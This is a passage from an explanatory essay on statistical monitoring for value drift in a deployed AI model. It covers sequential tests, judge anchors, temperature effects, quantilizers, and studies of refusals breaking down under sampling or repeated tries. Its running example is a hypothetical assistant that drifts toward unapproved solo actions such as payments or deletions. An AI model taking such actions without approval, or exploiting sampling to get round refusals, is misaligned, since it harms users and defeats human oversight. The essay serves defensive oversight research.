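In the running example, the gambler could start with a wealth of 1 and bet that the share of solo actions has risen from 11.9% to 15%. Each decision multiplies the wealth by

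- 0.15/0.119, or about 1.26, if the assistant acts alone
- 0.85/0.881, or about 0.965, if it asks

If the share is still 11.9%, the average multiplier is 0.119 × 1.26 + 0.881 × 0.965 = 1, so the bet is fair. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), by Ramdas and Wang, covers Ville's inequality, which implies that when the bet is fair, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If overseers raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if they check after every decision.

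A typical day at 11.9% roughly halves the wealth, while a typical day at 15% more than doubles it. As the assistant drifts, the wealth falls for six days and then grows faster and faster. On its average path, it passes 20 on day 16, but chance can move the alarm several days earlier or later.

An e-process detects drift much more slowly if it has already run for a long time without any. After 200 days without drift, the gambler has lost almost everything and must first win it back. If the gap then started to rise by 0.02 a day, the alarm would come about 53 days after the rise began, instead of 16.

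The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, solves this by forgetting past losses. It gives each decision a score, here the logarithm of the multiplier, which is 0.230 for a solo action and -0.036 for a question. The running total is

S(t) = max(0, S(t-1) + score)

so it returns to zero whenever it would become negative. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe the same idea in terms of wealth. Imagine that a new gambler with a wealth of 1 starts at every decision, and overseers follow whichever gambler is currently richest.

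Because CUSUM keeps restarting, it will eventually raise a false alarm. Overseers control the average time until then, called the average run length. If the alarm level is a wealth of 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α decisions. To average at least 1,000 days at 200 decisions a day, overseers would set the level at 200,000, or a CUSUM total of 12.2. The assistant's total would reach that level around day 20, only a few days later than the e-process, and the delay would be similar if the drift began on day 200.

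*E-detectors* (2022), by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, extends this guarantee to data that are not independent and identically distributed. The bets must still be fair or worse given everything that has already happened, so the baseline must be accurate. A share estimated from 2,000 decisions has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the true share were 12.6% instead of 11.9%, the gambler's bets would be slightly favourable even without drift, and false alarms would be more frequent than the guarantee allows.

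Zhou and colleagues replace the exact baseline with a sample and prove that the guarantee holds as the sample grows. In their experiments, as few as 30 baseline observations were enough to control false alarms. A builder looking for a shift of 3 points should still collect far more, which is easy with a saved copy of the approved version.

Li's results suggest that a sequential test can control false alarms and still detect subtle changes. On the streams where the rolling test often failed, an e-process raised false alarms on 3%. It detected a subtle change, a switch to a different version of the judge, in 97% of runs with assistant answers and 83% with summaries. Li also tried Page-Hinkley, a test related to CUSUM, with an alarm level set on separate streams without drift. It raised few false alarms but detected the same change in only 8% of runs with assistant answers and 40% with summaries.

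Watching many situations separately also creates more chances of a false alarm. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine language models on about 14,000 questions. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer statistically significant. A simple correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so for 40 situations overseers would raise the e-process alarm level from 20 to 800.

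### Keeping the original baseline

*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), by Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, distinguishes fixed alarm limits, which come from an initial period, from adaptive limits, which come from a moving window of recent observations. Adaptive limits suit systems whose normal behaviour changes over time, but they can also adjust to the drift that overseers want to detect and so fail to flag it.

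Suppose the assistant's gap rises by only 0.002 a day, a tenth of the usual speed. The share of solo actions would then rise by at most half a percentage point from one ten-day window to the next, far too little to detect with 2,000 decisions. A monitor that compared neighbouring windows could miss the assistant's shift from asking to acting alone over 1,000 days. Comparing each window with a fixed baseline would reveal the change soon after day 133, when the share reaches 15%.

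Comparing neighbouring windows is a good way to find sudden changes, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes this use. Leshin and colleagues start with a fixed baseline but replace it after each detected change. Overseers of an AI's values can add either method as a check, but they should always keep comparing the AI with the version they approved.

### When the judge changes

Overseers can count the assistant's solo actions directly from its log. Other measures need a judge, such as the model that decided whether each answer in Kaplan's experiments was aligned. If the provider updates the judge, the counts can change even though the system under test has not.

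Li solves this with anchors, which are saved answers that people have already scored. The current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, and a separate e-process tracks the difference between the judge's scores and the human ones. The saved answers never change, so drift in the system can't affect this difference, and if the difference changes, the judge must have changed.

A stricter judge can set off both alarms because it gives lower scores to both the system's new answers and the anchors. Li therefore adds a waiting period after the main alarm, called a guard window. If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or during the guard window, overseers blame the judge. Otherwise, they blame the system once the window ends.

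Li tested this by giving the judge a stricter scoring prompt partway through each stream. The method used 200 anchors and scored one anchor for every five new items. In half of the 120 runs for each kind of text, the system also got worse. The table shows the number of runs in which the method wrongly attributed the change to the system alone.

| Guard window | Assistant answers, out of 120 | Summaries, out of 120 |
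|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

The prompt lowered the summaries' scores more, so the anchor alarm came sooner. A longer window made errors rarer but delayed any finding that the system had changed. Too few anchors made the method nearly useless. In 60 runs with assistant answers, only the judge was changed, this time by artificially shifting its scores. With 50 anchors, one for every 20 items, and a guard window of 50, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of those runs.

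The method can also miss value drift. If the judge and the system both change, the verdict is that the judge changed, and overseers might dismiss a real problem. To guard against this, overseers can save the system's answers from the baseline period. After a change of judge, they can have the new judge score both the old and the recent answers, so that both are held to the same standard.

### Separating changed values from changed randomness

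An engineer or a software update might change the temperature, which would shift the odds without any drift in the AI's values. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to 100% across the questions. Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0 raises its average score from 67% to 75%, although it knows no more than before.

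Overseers need situations with different starting gaps to tell the two causes apart. The next table shows four situations in which the log-odds of acting alone start at -2, -1, 1 and 2, with T = 1. In one case T doubles, and in the other T stays at 1 while every gap rises by 0.5.

| Log-odds before | Share before | Log-odds if T doubles | Share if T doubles | Log-odds if gaps rise by 0.5 | Share if gaps rise by 0.5 |
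|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 11.9% | -1 | 26.9% | -1.5 | 18.2% |
| -1 | 26.9% | -0.5 | 37.8% | -0.5 | 37.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.5 | 62.2% | 1.5 | 81.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1 | 73.1% | 2.5 | 92.4% |

Doubling T halves all the log-odds, which moves every share towards 50%. Drift adds 0.5 to all the log-odds, which moves every share upwards. Overseers who watched only the situation whose log-odds started at -1 would see the share rise from 26.9% to 37.8% in both cases, because the share depends only on d/T.

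With several situations, overseers can plot the new log-odds against the old and fit a straight line:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The slope b is the old temperature divided by the new one, and the intercept a is the drift divided by the new temperature. In the table, doubling T gives b = 0.5 and a = 0, while drift gives b = 1 and a = 0.5. If both happened together, b would be 0.5 and a would be 0.25.

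Situations on both sides of indifference are the most useful for telling a change in the gap from a change in T. Suppose the share in the first situation rises from 11.9% to 15%. This could mean that the gap has risen by 0.27 or that T has risen to 1.15. The share in the last situation would be 90.6% if the gap has risen and 85.0% if T has. About 300 draws would usually be enough to tell which is right.

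This method assumes that drift moves all the gaps by the same amount. If every preference had halved in strength, the frequencies would be the same as if T had doubled. If drift affected only some preferences, the points would not lie on a line, and overseers would have to examine the situations one by one.

A record of the temperature helps resolve these cases. When software makes the draws, overseers can also test the software directly by entering two fixed values with a known gap and counting the results. The model plays no part in this test, so a change in the frequencies means the software's randomness has changed. The test can't detect extra noise in the values the model supplies.

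Overseers shouldn't rely on a general-purpose monitor to detect a small change in temperature. Leshin and colleagues deliberately changed models on their own server and compared the resulting text, using 800 short requests per check. Their monitor detected a different model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect.

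### Pooling decisions across copies

A company that runs many copies of the same model can detect drift sooner by counting their decisions together. Ten copies of the assistant would make 2,000 decisions a day. With ten-day windows and an equally large baseline, the smallest detectable rise would fall from 3 percentage points to 0.9, and the alarm could come around day 9 instead of day 18. This calculation assumes that all the copies drift together and that their draws are independent.

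The copies might not drift together if each has its own memory. If one copy's share rises by 3.1 points and the other nine stay the same, the pooled share rises by only 0.31 points, which is too little to detect. Li found a similar problem when answer quality fell on only one topic. A test that combined all topics didn't detect the mild decline at any of the three sampling rates Li tried, but separate tests for each topic could detect it at the same rates. Overseers should therefore test each copy, or each group of copies with a shared memory, as well as the total.

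The draws might not be independent if the copies share a seed, the number software starts from when it generates random numbers. Suppose ten copies with the same seed handle identical situations in the same order. They all make the same choices, so 2,000 recorded decisions contain only 200 independent draws. The true standard error is then about 3.2 times (√10) what the formula gives, and a single test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so 54% of the time.

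Shared context has a milder version of the same effect. Decisions in one conversation depend on the same user and earlier messages, and copies that read the same news or documents may react alike. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds that users adapt to a model's earlier responses and tools feed their results back to it, so later interactions depend on earlier ones.

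Miller measured the effect of such groups on tests of Anthropic models. For a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the estimate that assumed independent questions. For a set of maths problems in several languages, it was nearly twice the corresponding estimate. Overseers can allow for this by treating each conversation, or all the decisions that share a context, as one unit when they estimate the error. Chandrahas's software does this by resampling whole groups instead of individual answers.

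As with the cautious and bold sets of values, a changing mix of users can raise the share without any drift. Suppose the assistant acts alone in 8% of decisions for small customers and 28% for large ones. If large customers account for 20% of decisions, the overall share is 12%. If they grow to 35%, it rises to 15%. Pooling more copies would make overseers more confident that something had changed, but wouldn't show whether it was the assistant's values or the mix of users.

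Overseers can correct for this by calculating the share within each group and weighting the groups as they were in the baseline. In this example, the corrected share stays at 12%. The correction works only for differences they have recorded, so a fixed panel is still useful as a check. If the share rises in real decisions but not on the panel, the cause is more likely a change in the assistant's work than in its values.

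## How much to randomize, and what the unwanted actions cost

The temperature T determines how many bad draws the assistant makes while it still prefers asking, and how much each bad draw reveals about the preference gap d.

### Information per decision and per bad draw

Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), a study of choices between two options, uses the same measure for how strongly choice probabilities respond to a small change in the situation. Here the unknown quantity is d. An estimate of d from a single softmax decision has a variance of about T²/(p(1-p)), as in the comparison with budget shares, and the information is the inverse of that variance:

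p(1-p)/T²

Twice as much information per decision means that overseers need half as many decisions for the same precision. Each decision produces p bad draws on average, so dividing by p gives the information per bad draw:

(1-p)/T²

The table shows both quantities at the starting gap of -2.

| Temperature | Chance of acting alone | Information per decision | Information per bad draw |
|---|---|---|---|
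| 2 | 26.9% | 0.049 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.071 | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 0.005 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000002% | 0.0000002 | 100 |

At a gap of -2, lowering the temperature T from 1 to 0.25 makes each solo action about 18 times as informative, because the frequency of solo actions depends more steeply on the gap. If the gap rises from -2 to -1.5, solo actions become about 1.5 times as common at T = 1 and 7.4 times as common at T = 0.25. But solo actions are also much rarer at the lower temperature, so overseers need about 20 times as many decisions to estimate the gap with the same precision.

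Very high temperatures have no such advantage. The information per decision peaks when T is about 0.42 times the size of the gap. Above that, each decision gives less information and the assistant makes more bad draws. At a gap of -2 the peak is at T = 0.83, so even T = 1 is slightly too high for this assistant at the start.

### Comparing temperatures in the running example

The next table shows the day by which the chance of an alarm is close to 80% if the gap rises by 0.02 a day. The first three rows use the sample-size formula with a ten-day window and a ten-day baseline. That formula is unreliable when solo actions are very rare, so the last two rows assume overseers have measured the baseline with a long run of the approved version. The overseers raise the alarm after four solo actions in ten days at T = 0.25, and after the first one at T = 0.1.

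| Temperature | Day of alarm | Bad draws by then | Bad draws expected by then without drift | Bad draws in a year without drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 1,413 | 1,291 | 19,600 |
| 1 | 18 | 508 | 429 | 8,700 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 103 | 68 | 1,300 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 9 | 2 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 67 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 delays the alarm by only a day and removes four fifths of the bad draws. Lowering it further to 0.25 delays the alarm by another 11 days and leaves about nine bad draws, compared with the two expected without drift. With only a ten-day baseline, the alarm at T = 0.25 would come around day 38, so a long baseline is especially useful at low temperatures.

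At T = 0.1, a single solo action is strong evidence of drift, and the alarm still comes about a month before the flip. But this relies on the assistant following softmax almost perfectly. If misreadings led it to act alone by mistake on one request in 10,000, overseers would have about seven false cases a year to investigate. At T = 0.25, the same mistakes would add only about 30% to the baseline count of solo actions.

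A low temperature also leaves overseers less time to respond if values drift faster than expected. If the gap rose by 0.2 a day, the best option would change on day 10. The alarm would come about five days before that at T = 0.25, and two or three days before at T = 0.1. A builder therefore has to decide how fast a drift the alarm should catch and how long overseers need to respond, then choose the lowest temperature that leaves enough time.

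Larger deployments can use lower temperatures. With N decisions a day, solo actions reach one a day when the gap is about -T × log N. At T = 0.1, this happens on day 74 for one assistant making 200 decisions a day, and on day 50 for a hundred copies making 20,000 between them, provided the copies drift together.

### When the warning does more harm than the flip

At T = 1, the assistant has randomly chosen about 500 bad actions by the time the alarm goes off. A policy that always picks its best option takes 200 solo actions after it flips if overseers stop it the same day, so in that case randomizing does more harm. The comparison changes if overseers need longer to stop it.

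| Policy | Solo actions if stopped on the evening of the alarm | If stopped 10 days later | If stopped 30 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option | 200 | 2,200 | 6,200 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 508 | 864 | 1,772 |
| Softmax, T = 0.5 | 103 | 197 | 530 |
| Softmax, T = 0.25 | 9 | 20 | 103 |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 1 or 2 | 11 | 474 |

T = 0.1 causes the least harm if overseers respond within ten days. If they take 30 days, the assistant is almost indifferent by the time they stop it, and T = 0.25 causes less harm.

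These figures are for drift that starts on day 0, but it might start much later or never. Suppose the assistant first runs for a year without drift, and overseers need ten days to stop it after an alarm. At T = 1, it makes 8,700 bad draws in that year to avoid about 1,300 solo actions later, so the randomness does more harm than good even if drift is certain. At T = 0.5, it makes 1,300 bad draws to avoid about 2,000 solo actions, which is worthwhile only if the chance of drift is above about two thirds. At T = 0.25, it makes 24 bad draws to avoid about 2,180 solo actions, so a 1.1% chance of drift is enough to make the randomness worthwhile.

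These comparisons stay the same if every solo action becomes ten times as harmful, but they change if an action does more harm after the flip than before it. For example, one unapproved payment might be easy to refund, while 200 in a day might empty an account. With a same-day stop, T = 1 breaks even with the best-option policy if each action after the flip is about 2.5 times as harmful as an isolated bad draw.

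Some bad draws are more serious than others, and softmax makes the serious ones rarer if the model scores them lower. By the model's own values, a bad draw loses the difference in value between the best option and the one drawn. With two options, the expected loss per decision is never more than about 0.28T, however large the difference. If the assistant values asking above acting alone by 2 on a routine job and by 6 on a grave one, at T = 1 it acts alone in 11.9% of the routine jobs and 0.25% of the grave ones. This protection disappears if the model fails to recognise which jobs are grave.

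### Irreversible actions and long tasks

Suppose one of the 200 daily decisions is whether to delete records that have no backup, and the model gives it the same gap of -2 as the others. At T = 0.25, the assistant has an 11.5% chance of randomly choosing to delete the records within a year, even without drift. A best-option assistant would delete them only if its values changed enough to reverse its choice. If that deletion outweighs all other harm, randomizing makes things worse unless the chance of that change is above 11.5%.

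Overseers can avoid most of this problem by excluding the deletion decision from the random draw. The other 199 decisions provide nearly as much information about drift, as long as the preferences change together.

Small risks also add up over a long task. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one over 100 steps is

1 - 0.999^100 = 9.5%

Over 1,000 steps it is 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the general form the aggregate risk. It is 1 minus the product of the chances of avoiding the behaviour on each occasion, so it also works when the risk differs between steps.

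At a gap of -2 and T = 0.25, the assistant has a 3.3% chance of at least one bad draw in 100 steps. To keep the risk for a whole task at r or below over n steps, the temperature has to be at most about

the size of the gap / log(n/r)

For a 1% risk over 100 steps, the temperature limit is 2/9.2, or 0.22. For 1,000 steps, it is 0.17. The limit falls slowly as tasks get longer, but each reduction in temperature also delays the warning.

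The harm from an unwanted action depends on whether later steps can correct it. An agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it can't take back a customer's details after emailing them to the wrong address. A builder can also make the random draw once, at the start of a task, for example to decide whether the assistant will ask for approval while it works. This keeps the risk per task at p, but gives overseers only one observation per task.

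### Forecasting the rarest cases

The formulas above give every decision the same chance of a bad draw, but in practice the chance varies by situation. An average of 0.03% over 1,000 situations could mean that every situation has that chance, or that ten have a 3% chance and the rest have almost none. In the second case, overseers could remove nearly all the risk if they could identify those ten situations and exclude them from the draw.

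Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast how bad the worst cases will be in a large deployment. They start with a request's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to it shows a certain behaviour. Even when a model nearly always refuses a request, there is a small chance it will comply, so this probability is more informative than a single answer. They measure it for each request in a small test set and extrapolate from the ten highest values.

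The extrapolation uses a pattern in extreme values. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests moves the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability towards zero by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 requests and 0.1% among 1,000. The base-10 logarithm has moved from -4 to -3, a quarter of the way to zero. Moving a quarter of the remaining distance twice more gives about -2.25 and -1.69, so the forecast is about 0.6% among 10,000 requests and 2% among 100,000.

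To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted risk was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. When they forecast the single worst request across a range of test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

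A builder could use the same method before deployment to estimate the highest chance of a bad draw on any single request the assistant will receive in a year. The forecasts depend on only ten test requests, so they are sensitive to which requests the test set includes. They also assume that the deployed system receives the same kinds of requests as the tested one, and that the model stays the same. Value drift would break the second assumption, so overseers would need to repeat the forecast after each update.

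### Limiting harm with a quantilizer

A quantilizer limits the harm from random choice in another way. It starts with a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under a policy that the designers trust. D might describe how often careful employees take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by value, keeps the best ones until they account for a share q of the probability in D, and draws from those in proportion to D. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the probability Q(a) of each action as follows:

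- D(a)/q if the action is above the cut-off
- whatever probability remains if it is exactly at the cut-off
- zero if it is below the cut-off

No action can therefore be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted policy:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it does. A quantilizer raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so it can't raise the expected harm by more than that either. If employees cause a disaster once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 1,000, even if its values rank the disastrous action first. A best-option policy with the same mistaken values would take that action every time.

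Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best possible policies when no action's probability may exceed D(a)/q. The most valuable policy gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows and the rest none, as a quantilizer does.

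*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the approach to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is almost certainly safe, but a very selective search might favour the rotten apple. The designers don't need to know which actions are dangerous, as long as the trusted policy rarely takes them.

Softmax has no such limit, because it gives the highest probability to whatever the system values most. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Real goals had a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile appeared to have a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Agents using softmax or epsilon-greedy choice could not overcome the false reward, while quantilizing helped. If an agent chose directly between that tile and four real goals, softmax at T = 0.05 would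 pick the corrupt tile 65% of the time, compared with 20% for an even draw from all five.

Under softmax, each extra unwanted option adds to the total probability of taking one. With one good option and 1,000 unwanted ones at a gap of -2, an assistant would take an unwanted one 25% of the time at T = 0.25. A quantilizer limits their combined probability to at most 1/q times what it is under the trusted policy, however many there are.

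These guarantees depend on the base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted one would come from. They also note that reducing q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". The guarantees weaken quickly as the number of steps grows. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws separately at each of two steps, a harmful pair of actions can be 100 times as likely as under the trusted policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps, but assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the others.

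Carey proves that the guarantee also depends on how the system's values can be wrong. It holds if the values may greatly overestimate an action but can't greatly underestimate it. If errors in both directions can be unlimited, only imitating the trusted policy is guaranteed to be safe. In each of three simulated tasks, policies that maximised a flawed score exploited the flaw and did worse than quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. The guarantee applied only to pinball.

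The practical objection to quantilizers is that they give up too much performance. The restriction applies to all of a system's planning, including the many decisions where the best action would be harmless. If D describes human choices and q is 0.1, the quantilizer's average choice is only about as good, by its own values, as the 95th percentile of human choices. In *when to use quantilization*, an informal version of the analysis, Carey suggests that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough. Developers who want a system to far outperform people would probably find it too restrictive.

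Quantilizers are also poor at showing drift because they choose by rank. Suppose careful employees would act alone in 5% of the assistant's decisions, and q is 0.5. While the assistant prefers asking, asking fills the whole permitted half, so the assistant never acts alone. On day 100, acting alone becomes the top-ranked option, and its probability jumps from zero to 0.05/0.5, or 10%. Overseers get no warning before the jump, but the assistant then takes 20 solo actions a day instead of the 200 that a best-option policy would take, so it does a tenth of the harm.

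A builder could combine the two rules by using softmax at T = 0.25 but capping the chance of acting alone at 10%. The warning would still come around day 30, before the assistant reached the cap around day 73. If overseers missed the warning, the flip would lead to at most 20 solo actions a day. Once the assistant reached the cap, the count of solo actions would no longer show how far its values had moved.

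### Keeping some decisions out of the draw

A language model's sampling temperature controls how randomly it chooses words. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes this from the temperature that describes how closely choices follow values. But raising the sampling temperature can change a model's decisions, because the model samples the words of a refusal too. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models at a sampling temperature of 2 on prompts they refused when always choosing the most likely word. On average, the models refused only 91.9% of the time.

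In Howard and colleagues' remedy, the model begins its answer without randomness. If the opening matches a known refusal phrase, the model continues and returns that answer. Otherwise, the software discards the opening and generates a new answer at the high temperature. This raised the share of refusals kept to 98.3% and increased the typical response time for other prompts by 2.2–4.3%. At least 98.1% of prompts the model would not have refused still got an ordinary random answer.

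The gate made a bigger difference when the model answered each prompt ten times. Without it, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts that a model would normally refuse got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. With it, 1.5% to 11.9% did. Most of the remaining failures began with wording missing from the list of known refusals. Howard and colleagues give no formal guarantee, and the method adds no protection for harmful requests that the model would answer anyway.

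The assistant could use a similar gate for irreversible actions. Before each draw, the software would check whether asking a person is the best option, and if so the assistant would ask. This prevents bad draws in those decisions, but it also removes the warning of drift that those draws could give. If the assistant's values drifted until it preferred to act alone, the gate would let the action through, just as a best-option policy would. A safer gate would require a person's approval for a fixed list of actions, whatever the assistant prefers.

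If the software excludes 20 of the 200 daily decisions from the random draw, the alarm at T = 0.25 comes only about a day later. But a count that excluded bank transfers would not change if the assistant became more willing to make them without asking and its other preferences stayed the same.

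## Predictability and repeated attempts

Random choice makes an assistant's individual actions hard to predict but leaves its totals predictable. If the chance of a solo action is 2%, then 10,000 decisions produce about 200 solo actions, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, but nobody can predict which decisions will produce them. Anyone who knows the sign of the preference gap can predict every action of a best-option assistant, but its total can jump from zero to 10,000 when the sign changes.

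An operator mostly needs to know the total, and one who plans for 230 corrections will rarely need more. An auditor can also use the total, because a count of 260 would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number, so either the stated odds are wrong or something has changed. But an auditor who reads only 50 files has a 36% chance of finding no solo actions.

A steady total of unapproved actions is little help to a person whose payment went out without approval. That person wants to know what the assistant will do in a particular case and, afterwards, why it did it. An incident investigator trying to reproduce an action that has a 2% chance of occurring on each run would need about 149 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Reproducing it would reveal little about the cause, since a single unapproved action could result from chance or from changed values.

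### Unequal treatment of identical cases

Two customers who send identical requests will be treated differently 3.9% of the time if p is 2%, and half of the time if p is 50%. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) discuss this objection for classifiers, which sort cases into categories, in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*. A random classifier can even give the same person different results on two occasions, which conflicts with the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. Cotter and colleagues add that people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust how it works, whatever their own result. That defence is weaker when the draw leads the assistant to act badly, because a lottery is a reasonable way to share out something scarce, but the assistant could have asked for approval in both cases.

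A best-option policy always treats identical cases the same way, but a tiny difference between two cases can reverse its choice. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, use a definition of fairness under which two people's chances may differ only in proportion to how different their cases are, plus a small allowance. Softmax does well by this standard. At T = 1, if the gaps for two requests differ by 0.02, the chances of a solo action differ by at most half a percentage point. If one gap is just below zero and the other just above, a best-option assistant always asks about the first request and never asks about the second.

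### What a recorded draw restores

Software can make the draw by generating a random number u, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and having the assistant act alone if u is below p. An investigator who has u and p can check that the action followed from the draw, and can also work out what the approved version would have done with the same draw. Suppose that on day 25 of the running example, when p is 18.2% at T = 1, the software draws 0.15 and the assistant acts alone. The approved version had a p of 11.9%, so it would have asked, which means the drift changed the action. If the draw had been 0.05, both versions would have acted alone.

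Recording the random seed has the same effect, because the software can regenerate every draw from it. The record gives the customer an explanation and lets the auditor check for tampering, but it doesn't make the two customers' treatment equal. The operator has to keep the seed secret while it is in use, since anyone who had it could predict the draws.

Reusing the same draws can also make drift easier to detect. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran different language models with the same random numbers, so that neither model in a comparison would benefit from luckier draws. This leaves each model's own odds unchanged, but makes the difference between two models less noisy if they tend to succeed and fail together. In tests of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on three benchmarks, it reduced the number of samples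 needed by up to 75%. They also prove that sharing random numbers always helps when there are only two possible answers and the sampling method meets a consistency condition, which the draw described above satisfies.

The reduction in sample size could be larger for the assistant. If the approved version and the current one get the same request and the same u, they can disagree only when u falls between their values of p. For a rise from 11.9% to 15%, that happens in 3.1% of requests. The variance of the difference per request falls from 0.23 to 0.03, so overseers need about 250 shared requests in each period instead of 1,900. Sharing a seed helps here because overseers are comparing two versions, though it is a problem when they add up the choices of many copies.

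A seed may not be enough to replay a decision if the language model samples its own words. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling, and that a replay also needs repeatable arithmetic and serving. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how the arithmetic can vary. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the answer to one request can depend on how busy the server is.

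To show the effect, the lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later method that slows down only the requests that need to be repeatable, which would suit an assistant that makes a few consequential decisions among many routine ones.

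Rounding matters much less if ordinary software makes the draw from values the model supplies. An error of 0.001 in the gap changes p by at most 0.00025 at T = 1, so it would alter at most one draw in 4,000. Under a best-option policy, the same error can reverse the choice whenever the gap is within 0.001 of zero.

### Refusals that change from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measures how often a model's decision changes, not just its wording. Larsen gave four open-weight models 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 answers in total. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or fully complied. The table shows the share of requests for which the five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same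 label.

| Temperature | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 12.6% |

At temperature zero, a model always takes the most likely next token, so it follows a best-option policy over tokens. The label still changed for 5–12% of requests, compared with about 12–24% at temperature 1.

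Some of these changes came from the judge, which ran with randomness. Larsen looked for requests where all five answers at temperature zero were exactly the same. Qwen 2.5 had 154 of these, and the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them, so at least 9 of that model's 81 changes were judge error. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would give mixed labels to about 50 of the 876 without any change in the model's behaviour. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 requests with identical answers. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models, so the overall share due to judge error is unknown.

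The models' own answers varied at temperature zero, though. Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Many of the label changes were minor shifts between partial compliance and refusal. Across all 20 settings, 24.9% of requests changed label on average, but this falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal.

The least stable requests were mostly borderline ones. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89.3% had fewer than 16 of 20 answers in the most common category, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. This fits the idea that choices vary most when a system is nearly indifferent between options. Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, without the software settings that make inference more repeatable, so larger models or more careful hosting might give steadier results. The measure also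 depends on how many seeds are tried. If a request has a 2% chance of an unusual answer, five tries would produce one only about 10% of the time, so more seeds would reveal more unstable requests.

### When someone can try again

Repetition turns a small chance into a large one. If each try is independent and has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

1 - 0.98^50 = 64%

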